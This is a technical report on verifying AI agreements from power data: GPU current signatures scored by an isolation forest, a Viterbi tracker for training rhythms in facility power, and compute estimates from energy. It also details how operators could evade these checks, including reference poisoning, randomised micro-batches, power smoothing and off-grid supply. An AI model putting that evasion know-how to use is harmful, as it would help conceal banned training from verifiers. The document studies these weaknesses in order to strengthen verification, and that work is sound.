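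Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe a hybrid approach in which the verifier runs the declared workloads on its own similar chips and records their signatures. The verifier then counts the hours in which the operator's chips show an expected signature, and checks by other means, such as re-running parts of the work, that the declared jobs are real. This avoids recording the reference signatures on hardware the operator controls, but the signatures have to carry over from one set of chips to another. Baker and colleagues warn that the verifier's chips could contain a backdoor, and that an operator might be able to finish a job in fewer hours without changing its signature, freeing time for other work.

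### A detector fitted only to declared work

Scher and Thiergart left to later work the question of how well signatures would separate permitted jobs from hidden ones. Researchers had already identified supercomputer jobs from their power draw, but only where nobody was trying to hide anything. Kimpson found no earlier experiment that tested a signature check with a sensor outside the chip, so he ran one.

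Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 NVL, using a probe on its power cables. The recordings cover 62 runs, and every AI workload used the same small language model, with 168 million parameters. The declared work consisted of decode, prefill and idling. He cut the recordings into five-second windows and described each window with 25 features adapted from those of Gargiulo and Kulp.

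He then fitted an isolation forest, a method for finding outliers, to about 57 minutes of declared work. Each of its 500 trees takes a random sample of the declared windows, picks a feature at random, and cuts the sample in two at a random value of that feature. It repeats this on the pieces until most windows stand alone or the tree reaches its maximum depth. A typical window has many close neighbours, so it takes many cuts to separate. An unusual window takes only a few. The standard score for a window $x$ is

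$$s(x) = 2^{-\bar h(x)/c(n)},$$

where $\bar h(x)$ is the number of cuts needed to isolate $x$, averaged over the trees, and $c(n)$ is the average number expected in a sample of $n$ windows. With the software's default sample of 256 windows, $c$ is about 10.2. A window that takes ten cuts therefore scores about 0.5, and one that takes five scores about 0.71.

The verifier also needs a threshold score above which a recording counts as too unusual. Kimpson set it at 0.629, the 95th percentile of scores from separate recordings of declared work, 14 minutes of decode and 14 minutes of idling. The recordings used to build the forest and those used to set the threshold together form the reference.

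When the check runs continuously, it scores a new, overlapping window every second. An alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold and ends after five windows in a row do not exceed it.

### What the check caught

Kimpson tested five ways to disguise training. In time-sharing, training and inference took turns on the GPU. In co-location, training ran as a second program beside the declared inference. The other three changed the timing of the training steps or lowered the GPU's power limit.

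The check flagged every co-located training window and at least 99.9% of the windows in each of the other groups, although the data used to fit the forest included no training workloads. These rates come from 13 runs totalling about three hours, and one of the five groups is a single 14-minute run. Kimpson recorded the runs while developing the check and measured detection on them before turning to the test day, so the rates are less independent than the results from that day.

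On the test day, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of time-shared training in declared inference, each lasting between 5.1 seconds and four minutes. He excluded four that the recording cut short, and the monitor detected the other 188. That count includes 47 episodes in which an alarm was already on at the start, perhaps left over from the previous episode. The median delay, calculated only from episodes that set off a new alarm, was 3.0 seconds. He recorded no co-located episodes that day, so these results cover only training that alternates with inference.

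There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That sounds reassuring, but for 8.35 of those hours the GPU was idle, and the alarm came during that time. Only 0.475 hours, less than half an hour, were declared decode, and none were prefill. If false alarms occur at random at a rate of $F$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $E$ hours is $e^{-FE}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

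$$F = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{E} \approx \frac{3.0}{0.475} \approx 6.3 \text{ per hour}.$$

The true rate could be far lower, but showing that it is at most one false alarm a day would take about 72 hours of decode without an alarm. Even the idle GPU's rate of one alarm in 8.35 hours would be a burden at scale, because 1,000 GPUs would together raise about 120 alarms an hour.

The results held when Kimpson varied the share of declared windows allowed above the threshold from 1% to 10%, and the alarm rule from two flags in three windows to five in five. At every setting, the monitor found all 188 episodes and raised at most two alarms on decode and four on the idle GPU. However, he took the threshold from recordings made the day after the test, and a real verifier would have to set it beforehand.

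### Loud and silent failures

These results depend on a complete and honest reference. When Kimpson changed the reference in several ways, the check sometimes raised alarms on declared work, which would alert the verifier to a problem. In other cases, it missed hidden training and raised no alarms on declared work, so it appeared to be working.

| Reference | Hidden training | Declared work | Failure |
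|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 episodes found | One alarm in 8.8 hours | None |
| Decode only | Every co-located window flagged | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
| Forest fitted to decode only, threshold set on decode and idling | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms | Silent |
| Complete, with 90 seconds of training in the threshold recordings | One co-located run missed entirely | Fewer flags than before | Silent |
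| Complete, with about four minutes of training in the forest's recordings | Full fine-tuning missed, LoRA still caught | No rise in flags | Silent |

An honest operator could still trigger alarms. If the operator declares decode, prefill and idling but the inspectors record only decode, the forest flags the other two as anomalous. The verifier can fix this by recording prefill and idling too.

The silent failure in the third row of the table happened because idling was included in the recordings used to set the threshold but not in those used to fit the forest. The forest had been fitted to decode alone, so idling scored high and raised the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786. Hidden training scored below that and was missed. Prefill was also missing from the forest's recordings and should have caused a loud failure, but it too scored below the threshold. A gap in the reference therefore shows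 up only if nothing else has raised the threshold.

An operator can deliberately cause a silent failure by training while the verifier records. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores from 340 windows. If 18 windows of training (90 seconds) are added, they make up just over 5% of the total, so the 95th percentile falls among the training scores. Kimpson's check then missed every window of the co-located run in which training and inference shared the GPU without either pausing. Using the 99th percentile to reduce false alarms makes the check more vulnerable, because four windows of training (20 seconds) were then enough.

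It takes more training windows to corrupt the forest's recordings, and the effect depends on the kind of training. With 50 windows of ordinary training, or 7% of the total, the forest accepted a full fine-tuning run it had not seen before but still flagged LoRA every time. The co-located run without pauses went completely undetected only once training made up 60% of the recordings.

This would also be a problem for honest operators under an agreement that bans large training runs but permits small ones. Scher and Thiergart mention training GPT-2, a small, old model, as a job that could have its own signature. But if the reference includes permitted training, the forest may also accept banned training. Kimpson's results suggest that his version of the check suits GPUs that are not supposed to train at all.

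### Authenticating the reference

The obvious remedy is to witness the recordings and ensure that the operator can't train during them. Kimpson did not have to solve this problem because his reference came from his own honest runs. Here, the recordings have to come from the monitored chip, whose software the operator controls.

Kimpson compares the reference to a template in nuclear disarmament, where inspectors want to confirm that an object is a real warhead before its dismantlement counts towards a treaty. They can measure attributes, such as the mass and isotopic proportions of its plutonium, or compare the object with a template. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes the template as a "golden copy", an object that the inspectors have already authenticated. A classifier that looks for marks of training resembles the attribute method. The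 signature check resembles the template method and shares its main weakness, which is that the value of every measurement depends on whether the template is authentic (*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, 2017).

*Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) suggests taking the template from a randomly chosen deployed missile during a surprise visit. A country that relies on its missiles for deterrence has a strong reason to arm them with real warheads. The closest equivalent for a GPU might be to record it without warning while it serves real customers. But co-location lets a GPU serve customers and train at the same time, so serving real customers doesn't prove that it is doing nothing else. AI companies also replace their models often, and each new model may need a new reference recording.

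Kimpson recommends three further precautions. One is to spread the recordings over several sessions. When he built small references from ten windows of a single decode run, they flagged an average of 29% of decode recorded on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run. Two runs recorded two days apart with the same protocol flagged 22% of each other. These references were much shorter than the main one and used a different flagging rule, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with the main reference's false-positive rate. They do show that a few minutes of recordings from one day don't reliably represent the same work on other days.

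Another precaution is to test the check on declared work that was not used to build it. Detector designers often hold back attacks for testing, but the failures in the table also came from gaps in the permitted work.

The last is to run positive controls, which means giving the check work that the verifier knows is training and seeing whether the check flags it. Ordinary training would have exposed the half-completed reference, because the check flagged only 0.17% of it with that reference and all of it with the complete one. It would not have exposed the 90 seconds of training in the threshold recordings, because ordinary training is so unlike declared work that the check still flagged at least 99.66% of it. The control has to resemble declared work as closely as the hidden training would, so the verifier still needs examples of disguised training to test the check, though not to build it.

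### A thin margin

Even with the complete reference, declared work and hidden training had similar scores. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while co-located training, ordinary training and non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The two ranges overlapped only at the first window of each decode run.

The co-located run without pauses came closest to passing, with a lowest score of 0.658. Kimpson resampled his two short recordings to estimate how far the threshold might have moved with other calibration data, and got a 95% interval of 0.545 to 0.641. The run's lowest score was only 0.017 above the top of this interval. An operator would only have to make co-located training slightly more like decode to get some windows through, and Kimpson did not test disguises tuned to pass the check.

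The threshold depended mostly on the idle recording, because idling scored higher than decode on the day Kimpson set it. Idle recordings were also less stable than decode recordings. The check flagged 9% of the idle windows used to set the threshold but only 0.1% of the idle windows from the day before. One possible cause is the missing filter in his equipment, which matters most when the GPU is idle.

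Decode was steadier. Over five runs on four days, the check flagged only the first window of each run, 5 of 850 windows in total. Three of those runs were part of the reference, so the fairest figure is the 0.6% of decode windows flagged on the test day.

### How classifiers fare on the same recordings

Kimpson also scored his recordings with two-stage random forests like those of Gargiulo and Kulp. The table shows how often each detector correctly flagged the co-located run without pauses and how often it wrongly flagged declared decode and prefill.

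| Detector | Co-located run without pauses | Declared decode | Declared prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | 100% | 0.6% | 0.6%, in its reference |
| Classifier fitted to Kimpson's declared work, training and disguises | 100% | 1.5% | 4%, in its training data |
| Classifier fitted to 300 new recordings made to Gargiulo and Kulp's design | 0.6% | 0% | 100% |
| Forest fitted to Gargiulo and Kulp's undisguised recordings | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
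| Forest fitted to their undisguised and disguised recordings | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The classifier fitted to Kimpson's own recordings did nearly as well as the signature check. For each group of disguises, he trained a version without that group's data and tested it on that group. These versions flagged every window except in the group with varied step timing, where the weakest run had 76% of its windows flagged. On the test day, the classifier found all 188 episodes but raised three false alarms in the 0.475 hours of decode, while the signature check raised none. The classifier had the advantage of being trained on recordings from the same GPU it monitored, including recordings of the declared work.

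The other three versions are closer to what a verifier would have if it trained a classifier elsewhere, and each failed on either prefill or the hidden run. Hardware can't explain why the 300-recording version failed, because Kimpson made those recordings with the same GPU and probe as the main ones, though with different workloads and at a different time. That classifier had done well on held-out recordings like those it was trained on, so a verifier who tested it only that way would have had no warning of the failure.

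Results on the published recordings were similarly misleading. Kimpson required the forests to flag at least 80% of ordinary training and at most 20% of declared decode and prefill combined, and both forests passed. The one trained on disguises flagged the prefill windows but not the decode windows. This came to only 16.7% of the declared work because there were five times as many decode windows. On a server that divided its time equally between the two, it would have flagged half.

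This comparison doesn't show that the signature check is better in general, since the check had recordings of exactly the work it had to accept. When Kimpson left prefill out of the reference, the check also flagged every prefill window. Its advantage is that the operator has to declare the workloads, so the verifier knows which recordings it needs, while a classifier trained elsewhere has to handle whatever the operator runs.

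### What an alarm means

An alarm from the signature check means only that the GPU did something the reference doesn't cover, which may not be training. On the test day, the monitor was in alarm for 99.8% of the time the GPU spent on undeclared non-AI work, such as plain matrix multiplication. These alarms are correct under an agreement that requires operators to declare everything, but the operator may only have forgotten to declare a harmless job. The score doesn't help distinguish such a job from undeclared training, since non-AI work and training scored about the same.

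An alarm also does not prove that a model learned anything. Kimpson included training runs that calculated every update and then discarded it, so the weights never changed. The check flagged every window of those runs, as it did for runs that applied the updates. The current depends on the computation, not on whether the operator keeps the result, so a verifier would need other evidence to determine whether a new model exists.

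Kimpson therefore compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which prompts an investigation but does not establish a violation. Baker and colleagues describe how a verifier might respond to an ambiguous finding. It could first ask for an explanation, then inspect the suspicious chips more heavily, then seek access to information it would not normally see, possibly including the code. In an extreme case, it could demand that the operator switch off the cluster during the investigation. These steps are burdensome for both sides, so they are feasible only if false alarms are rare, and less than half an hour of decode is too little data to show that they are.

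### One small model and three declared jobs

Kimpson did not test diluted LoRA, the disguise that evaded earlier detectors most often. The signature check might miss it too, because it uses features similar to those of the earlier detectors. However, the decoy inference used in this disguise would have to match the declared inference, or the check would flag the decoys.

The declared work was also unusually simple, with three jobs from a single small model. A real operator may serve dozens of models, with batch sizes and traffic that change through the day, and the reference would need to cover all of it. Each addition would require inspectors to record more, and may also widen the range of signals that the forest accepts, which would make hidden training harder to detect. Kimpson did not measure either effect, and the gap was already narrow with this simple workload.

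He used only one GPU, whereas Scher and Thiergart have in mind signatures for clusters of many chips. They are unsure whether a model would have the same signature on 16 GPUs as on 128. If not, inspectors would have to return for a new reference whenever an operator moved a model to a different number of GPUs.

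## Detecting large training runs from a data centre's power meter

The signature check needs a probe on every GPU it monitors. A large training run also makes thousands of chips raise and lower their power together, and this shared pattern reaches the cable that feeds their rack or building. A single meter on that cable can't show what one chip is doing, but it measures their combined power. Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power traces to test whether a verifier could find the pattern even when the operator tries to hide it.

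### Why a training cluster pulses

The chips in a synchronous run pause to exchange gradients at the same moment, so their dips in power add up. If $N$ chips each swing by $a$ watts in step, the total swings by $Na$. If they swing at unrelated moments, the total typically fluctuates by only about $\sqrt{N}\,a$. For 10,000 chips that each swing by 300 W, the total swings by 3 MW if they are in step and by about 30 kW otherwise.

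Serving a model is closer to the second case. *Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak* (2026) attributes changes in power draw during inference to differences between individual requests, not to computing phases that all the chips share.

Measurements of real training show the rhythm at several scales. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) reports the power draw of an H100 server during three training runs. The server peaked at 8.4 kW, 18% below its rated maximum, according to the summary in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026). *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) shows power on eight servers training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, all following a square-wave pattern with regular drops. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI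 and NVIDIA, includes a power trace from a large production run, with most of the fluctuation between 0.2 and 3 Hz.

Cloud providers noticed the difference in power use between training and inference before verifiers did, because it affects how many servers they can connect to one power supply. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* cites the 2023 POLCA study, which found that inference left about 21% of the power supply spare, while training left only about 3% because all the servers peaked at once.

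The rhythm of the load is useful because it is hard to tell what a load is from its size alone. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, points out that a steady 10 MW load could equally be a factory or a large hospital campus.

### A simulated data centre

Companies keep most facility-scale power recordings private, so Kimpson and colleagues generated their own. They took the training model from Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, who wanted to know whether AI data centres could set off oscillations in the power grid. Step $i$ of a run lasts

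$$T_i = \frac{1}{f_0(1+\xi_i)},$$

where $f_0$ is the run's rhythm, between 0.5 and 1.5 steps a second, and $\xi_i$ is a random variation of about 10%. Power stays high for 55–80% of the step and then drops by about 30% while the chips communicate.

Ko and Zhu chose these values from published measurements, including grid reports that linked AI data centres to oscillations near 1 Hz. They could not compare the result with facility recordings, but they say researchers at AWS and Meta found it consistent with their experience. The 30% drop is much smaller than the 80% drop that *EasyRider* gives for a single H100, so a real rhythm may be stronger than the simulated one.

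Kimpson and colleagues added a slow drift in $f_0$. Every step waits for the slowest GPU, so an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow the whole run for tens of seconds to hours.

Ko and Zhu did not model inference, so Kimpson and colleagues built their own model of it. They represent token generation as random noise between 0.1 and 4 Hz whose strength varies slowly, and add short bursts of prefill at random times. They deliberately made the noise strong enough that inference has more power than training at the frequencies of interest, but no single dominant frequency. The model is based on how serving software schedules requests, but they did not check it against measured traces.

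In the simulated facility, one large training run accounts for 90% of the AI load. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the other 10%. Kimpson and colleagues compared this with a simulation of the same facility running inference in place of the large run. The task is therefore to tell whether the facility's main job is training or inference, which is easier than finding a small training run among a lot of inference.

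### Following a rhythm that drifts

A perfectly steady rhythm would produce a sharp peak at $f_0$ in the spectrum of a five-minute recording, but drift spreads the peak over many frequencies until it no longer stands out. Kimpson and colleagues therefore use a Viterbi tracker, a method from passive sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a frequency as it changes.

The software first cuts the recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame it measures the power $S_{kj}$ of the fluctuations at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, where $k$ numbers the frequency and $j$ the frame. The result is a spectrogram, a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other. Each cell then gets a log-contrast,

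$$L_{kj} = \ln S_{kj} - \ln \tilde S_j,$$

where $\tilde S_j$ is the median power in that frame. A log-contrast of 0 is typical for the frame, and 3 means about twenty times the typical power.

A path through the grid picks one frequency in each frame. Its score is the average log-contrast along the path, less a penalty for every change of frequency. The tracker reports the score of the best path,

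$$V = \max_{\text{paths}}\;\frac{1}{n}\Bigl(L_{k_1,1} + \sum_{j=2}^{n}\bigl(L_{k_j,j} - \lambda\,|k_j-k_{j-1}|\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where $n$ is the number of frames, $k_j$ is the path's frequency in frame $j$, and $\lambda = 1$. Moving to the neighbouring frequency, 0.0625 Hz away, costs one unit, and moving two places costs two.

An invented grid with three frequencies and four frames shows how this works.

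| Frequency | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0000 Hz | 0 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.9375 Hz | −1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.8750 Hz | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 |

The rhythm starts at 0.875 Hz and speeds up. The values along a path that stays at 0.875 Hz sum to 3 + 3 − 1 − 1 = 4, an average of 1. No other fixed frequency has a higher average.

To find the best path, the tracker works from left to right and records the highest total any path can have on reaching each cell. For 0.9375 Hz in frame 3, a path could come from 1.0000 Hz with a total of 0 − 1 = −1, from 0.9375 Hz with 2, or from 0.8750 Hz with 6 − 1 = 5. The last total is the highest, so the cell's total is 5 plus its own contrast of 3, or 8.

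| Best total so far | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0000 Hz | 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.9375 Hz | −1 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.8750 Hz | 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

The highest final total is 10, so $V = 10/4 = 2.5$. The path with this total follows the rhythm through all four bright cells and includes penalties for two changes of frequency.

Random noise also produces bright cells, but they are scattered. If the four bright cells alternated between the lowest and highest frequencies, with −1 at the opposite extreme and 0 in the middle in each frame, a path through all of them would incur a penalty of six units and average only 1.5. The real grid has about 10⁴⁹ possible paths, but the frame-by-frame method finds the best one in fewer than 20,000 comparisons.

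Even pure noise has a best path, so the verifier needs a threshold. Kimpson and colleagues chose about 0.91, so that about 1% of the simulated traces without the large training run would exceed it. An example inference trace scored 0.73.

When the operator did not try to hide the run, the tracker detected every run with up to 0.4 Hz of drift and 96% with 1.5 Hz, the largest drift tested. A simpler test, which looks for a peak at one fixed frequency, detected 98% of runs without drift but only 59% at 0.1 Hz of drift and 23% at 0.4 Hz. A second fixed-frequency test detected at most 3% of runs, even without drift, because random variation in step length blurred the peak.

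Each rate comes from 200 traces with the hidden run and 200 without, and the threshold was set so that at most two of the traces without the run raised a false alarm. So few false alarms can't give a precise estimate of a 1% rate, so the true false-alarm rate may be a few times lower or higher.

### What the meter must record

Kimpson and colleagues found that the meter needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A longer average hides the rhythm, since a meter that averages over time $\tau$ reduces a fluctuation of frequency $f$ to a fraction

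$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi f\tau)}{\pi f\tau}\right|$$

of its size. For a rhythm of one step a second, half-second averaging keeps 64% of the swing and one-second averaging keeps none, because every reading then covers one whole cycle. In the simulation, one-second averaging cut detection to 32%, and taking only one reading a second cut it to 33%.

Two readings a second are enough only because the simulated meter doesn't filter out fast fluctuations before sampling. A 1.3 Hz rhythm therefore appears as a false 0.7 Hz rhythm, which the tracker still finds. A meter with a sharp filter would lose the 1.3 Hz rhythm and would need about 3.4 readings a second.

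Both figures are modest for a purpose-built meter, but the readings that data centres already collect do not always meet them. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* reports that in Meta's 150 MW cluster, rack power supplies average their readings over one second and the system logs a value every few seconds. The operator also controls those readings, so a verifier would want its own meter.

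The search range is a bigger concern because it assumes that a step takes between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds. The 175-billion-parameter runs in *MegaScale* took 6 to 32 seconds a step, so their main frequency is below the range, and some steps would not fit in a 16-second frame. Kimpson and colleagues note that the verifier can search lower frequencies by using longer frames, but they did not test how well this works.

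Long steps may contain faster cycles. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes fluctuations of 5 to 30 Hz within the high-power part of a slower cycle. These frequencies are above the tracker's current range.

### Eight ways to hide the rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight ways an operator who knows the detector and its threshold could disguise the large run. The table gives the largest share of five-minute windows that each disguise hid from the tracker.

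| Disguise | What the operator changes | Windows hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Random pauses | Adds idle time of random length after each step | 24% |
| Drifting pace | Adds idle time that makes the rhythm wander | 3% |
| Variable work | Processes a different amount of data in each step | 73% |
| Phase slip | Starts steps early or late at the same average pace | 0% |
| Relocation | Moves the rhythm towards the edge of the search range | 0% |
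| Softer transitions | Raises and lowers power gradually | 0% |
| Filled dips | Raises power while the chips communicate | 0% |
| Dilution | Gives the hidden run a smaller share of the load | 0% |

Random pauses are expensive. On a single A100 GPU, the setting that hid 24% of windows made training take 159% longer per token.

The results for filled dips and dilution may be too favourable to the verifier. Kimpson and colleagues left the small training and fine-tuning jobs undisguised, so the tracker may have picked up their rhythms once the large run was quieter. In the dilution test, the power freed by shrinking the large run also went to these small jobs, not to inference. In a separate test that mixed a training run with unrelated work, three classifiers using the tracker's score or other features of the trace always detected the run when it drew half of the load. Nobody has tested a company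 hiding a small share of training among its customers' requests.

Only extreme variation in the work per step hid the training run. Ordinary training in the simulation accumulates gradients from eight micro-batches before each weight update. The disguised run picks a random number of micro-batches for each step, so one step may have three and the next sixty. Step times vary so much that no path through the spectrogram stays bright for long. The chips never sit idle, so the operator processes as many tokens an hour as in ordinary training.

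The cost is that the model learns less from each token. Kimpson and colleagues use a formula from McCandlish and colleagues (2018), in which a step on $B$ micro-batches makes a fraction

$$h(B) = \frac{B}{B + B_{\text{noise}}}$$

of the progress that a step on unlimited data would make. $B_{\text{noise}}$ measures how much the gradients differ between micro-batches, and was about 14 in their experiments. Eight micro-batches then make 36% of the full progress, and 64 make 82%. The larger step uses eight times the data for a little over twice the progress.

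To measure this, they trained a 30-million-parameter language model on 400 million tokens, three times for each schedule. They compared two versions of the disguise.

| Version | Windows hidden | Extra computing to reach the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Some very large steps, average of 25 micro-batches | 55% | 267% |
| Average kept at eight micro-batches | 73% | 93% |

The version that hides more also slows training less, so a competent operator would choose it, and training would take 93% longer. A 100-day run would then take 193 days on the same chips. Tuning the training settings separately for undisguised and disguised runs reduced the extra time to 81%.

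It is uncertain whether the penalty would be as large for a frontier model. In the formula, the penalty shrinks as $B_{\text{noise}}$ grows. For the version with very large steps, it falls from 184% at $B_{\text{noise}} = 8$ to 53% at $B_{\text{noise}} = 128$. An operator whose normal batch size is far below $B_{\text{noise}}$ would lose little by varying the batch size.

The verifier could also improve the detector by adding up the evidence from all paths, instead of scoring only the best one as the tracker does. This raised detection of the cheaper version from 28% to 36% of windows, so most still went undetected.

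### Watching for a whole day

To stay hidden, a training run has to go undetected in every five-minute window. But with a 1% false-alarm rate per window, an honest facility would trigger about three alarms a day, so the verifier can't act on every flagged window.

Kimpson and colleagues combine the windows into one running total of evidence. For each window they calculate $p$, roughly the share of 5,000 simulated windows without the large run that score at least as high, and convert it to

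$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt p}.$$

They multiply these values and raise an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. An unremarkable window with $p = 0.5$ multiplies the total by 0.71, and a suspicious one with $p = 0.01$ multiplies it by 5. Two consecutive windows that score above all 5,000 comparison windows are enough for an alarm, since each multiplies the total by about 35. If the windows are independent, the verifier can stop at any time without raising the false-alarm rate above 0.1%. The simulation produced three false alarms in 2,000 honest days.

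Within six hours, the test detected every run with very large steps. Of the runs that used the cheaper version, it detected 44% within an hour and 87% within a day.

Watching for longer would not catch most of the other 13%, because the evidence did not grow on average for 25 of the 200 runs. The hardest runs to detect had rhythms between about 0.9 and 1.3 Hz. If all the undetected runs were in that range, roughly a third of the runs there escaped detection. Kimpson and colleagues drew the rhythms at random, but an operator who knew the detector could aim for that range. The 87% detection rate is therefore probably too high for such an operator.

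### Other loads that pulse

An alarm shows that the facility's power has a persistent rhythm, which may not come from training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five non-training loads with a similar cycle, including a non-AI program that repeats a calculation, inference requests that arrive at regular intervals, and a control circuit that switches power up and down. Their three classifiers labelled all five as training in at least 97% of traces.

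Some of these could occur in an honest facility. On a real A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that the card's own power management produces a rhythm of 0.31–0.45 Hz. The controllers on different cards should not run in step, so this rhythm would probably be faint across thousands of cards. Large batches of offline inference could be harder to dismiss, because they may repeat the same computation on many chips at once.

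For each facility, a verifier could keep a list of the frequencies at which power draw is known to fluctuate for harmless reasons, as gravitational-wave researchers do for noise in their instruments. However, an operator who knew the list could adjust a training run so that its power draw fluctuated at one of those frequencies.

Small runs and fine-tuning are also a problem if an agreement allows them, because the tracker will detect their rhythms but can't measure how large a run is. The simulated inference may also have a noisier power draw than real inference, because Kimpson and colleagues modelled it as one serving system instead of many independent ones. If real inference is less noisy, the small permitted runs would stand out more and might cause false alarms.

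All of these detection rates come from simulations, and the group could not check them on a single GPU. Its A100 had no other chips to communicate with, so the rhythm changed its power by only about 0.4%. The group plans to measure many GPUs with an external meter.

### Smoothing the power

The most serious threat to the method may be compliance with grid limits. Utilities limit power swings to protect the grid, and Choukse and colleagues give an example of a specification that restricts fluctuations between 0.1 and 20 Hz, which includes the tracker's whole search range. An operator that complied fully would weaken or remove the signal, even with no intention of evading a verifier.

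There are three ways to smooth the power swings of a training run. Software can run dummy calculations whenever the GPU is about to go quiet, which slowed training by less than 5% in tests. The GPU can also keep its own power above a set floor, as NVIDIA's GB200 chips can. In a simulation with the floor at 90% of the chip's rated power, this used 10.5% more energy. Short peaks above the rated power remain, so some of the rhythm might still be detectable. Finally, the racks can store energy, charging while the chips communicate and discharging while they compute.

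The amount of energy to store is small. In *EasyRider*'s example of a job that draws 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating, suppose that a step takes one second and computing takes 65% of it. The average power is then 25.2 MW, and the store has to absorb

$$(25.2 - 7)\ \text{MW} \times 0.35\ \text{s} \approx 6.4\ \text{MJ},$$

or about 1.8 kWh, which is less than a typical home battery holds. The difficulty is that it has to absorb this at 18 MW, every second, for weeks. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) notes that frequent charging wears batteries out. It proposes a cheaper method for facilities that run several training jobs, which is to delay some of them by a few seconds so that their peaks do not coincide.

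Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate an energy store large enough to flatten the load. They suggest that the verifier could meter the power between the store and the chips, or meter the store itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. Choukse and colleagues consider the rack the best place for the store, so the verifier's meters would have to go inside the racks.

Moving the meter doesn't help against dummy calculations, because they steady the GPU's own power draw. The filler program that flattened the power of Meta's cluster had less than a 3% effect on performance, and an operator can switch it on with a single setting. It would disguise training with far less overhead than varying the work per step. A verifier would then have to look for the dummy work, perhaps with a fast probe on individual GPUs, but nobody has tested whether a probe can recognise training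 under such a filler.

Training methods may also change. Choukse and colleagues urge developers to explore asynchronous training, in which chips do not wait for each other, because it would avoid the power swings, though they acknowledge that it can make models less accurate or slower to converge. Kimpson and colleagues exclude asynchronous training from their main study. As a stand-in, they simulated a run with a strongly irregular rhythm, which their three classifiers detected in 47%, 59% and 100% of traces. But in that simulation the chips' power still rose and fell together. If it did not, the dips would largely cancel out, and the facility's power would look more like that of a cluster serving models.

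An operator could also power the training from a source the meter doesn't measure. *How to Catch a GPU* describes generating power off the grid as a fairly simple way to conceal a facility of any size. At a declared site, the verifier would need to check that the meters cover every power supply, including on-site generators.

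## How much hidden computation a power reading can rule out

The rhythm tracker can suggest that a data centre is training a model, but it can't measure how large the run is. To check a run against a compute threshold, such as the 10²⁶ operations in Executive Order 14110, a verifier also needs to know how many operations the chips performed. Power looks like a promising way to estimate this, because every operation uses energy.

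Baker and colleagues call this kind of check compute accounting. The verifier estimates the total computation and compares it with the amount the declared work would account for. They warn that there is no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation, which can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of its peak.

For ordinary training, power still gives a fair estimate of computation. *FLOP Around and Find Out*, a project supported by the University of Chicago Existential Risk Laboratory, ran small training jobs in 88 configurations on two NVIDIA V100 GPUs. The author calibrated an estimator on two-thirds of the configurations and tested it on the rest. Its median error was 15.1% with power, memory activity and NVLink traffic as inputs, and 12.9% with power alone. A small neural network using several signals reached 10.4%. The author then tried to defeat the estimator with disguises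 that at most doubled the GPU-hours. The strongest disguise raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst single estimate was 41% too low.

Those runs all used 16-bit arithmetic on random tokens, so the energy used per operation could not vary much. An operator who controls the chip can vary it much more. Kimpson and colleagues worked out how much computation such an operator could hide from a power meter in the worst case.

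### Different work, same power

A chip uses energy when its circuits switch between 0 and 1. If it performs $F$ operations a second, its power is

$$P = rF + P_0,$$

where $r$ is the energy per operation and $P_0$ is the overhead, meaning the power it draws without computing anything. The energy per operation is

$$r = \alpha\,\frac{C}{N}\,V^2,$$

where $V$ is the supply voltage, $C$ the electrical capacitance of the circuits, $\alpha$ the share of that capacitance that switches in each clock cycle, and $N$ the number of operations completed per cycle. The clock speed cancels out, because a faster clock raises power and the rate of operations in the same proportion. It matters only indirectly, since a faster clock needs a higher voltage.

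A meter measures only total power, $P$. If it reads 300 W and the overhead is 100 W, the chip could be doing 100 trillion operations a second at 2 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) each, or 200 trillion at 1 pJ each. Because many different workloads produce the same reading, the verifier can't calculate the amount of computation from power without knowing the energy per operation, $r$.

The operator controls $r$ in four ways. Kimpson and colleagues measured three of them on an NVIDIA A100 by repeating one matrix multiplication in 60 variants.

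| What the operator varies | Typical change in energy per operation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number format, from 32-bit floating point to 8-bit integers | 13.5 times | measured |
| Values in the matrices | 1.88 times | measured |
| Whether the data comes from on-chip cache or main memory | 1.04 times | measured |
| Voltage | about 1.5 times | assumed |

The most expensive variant cost 19.5 pJ per operation and the cheapest 0.786 pJ, a 25-fold range.

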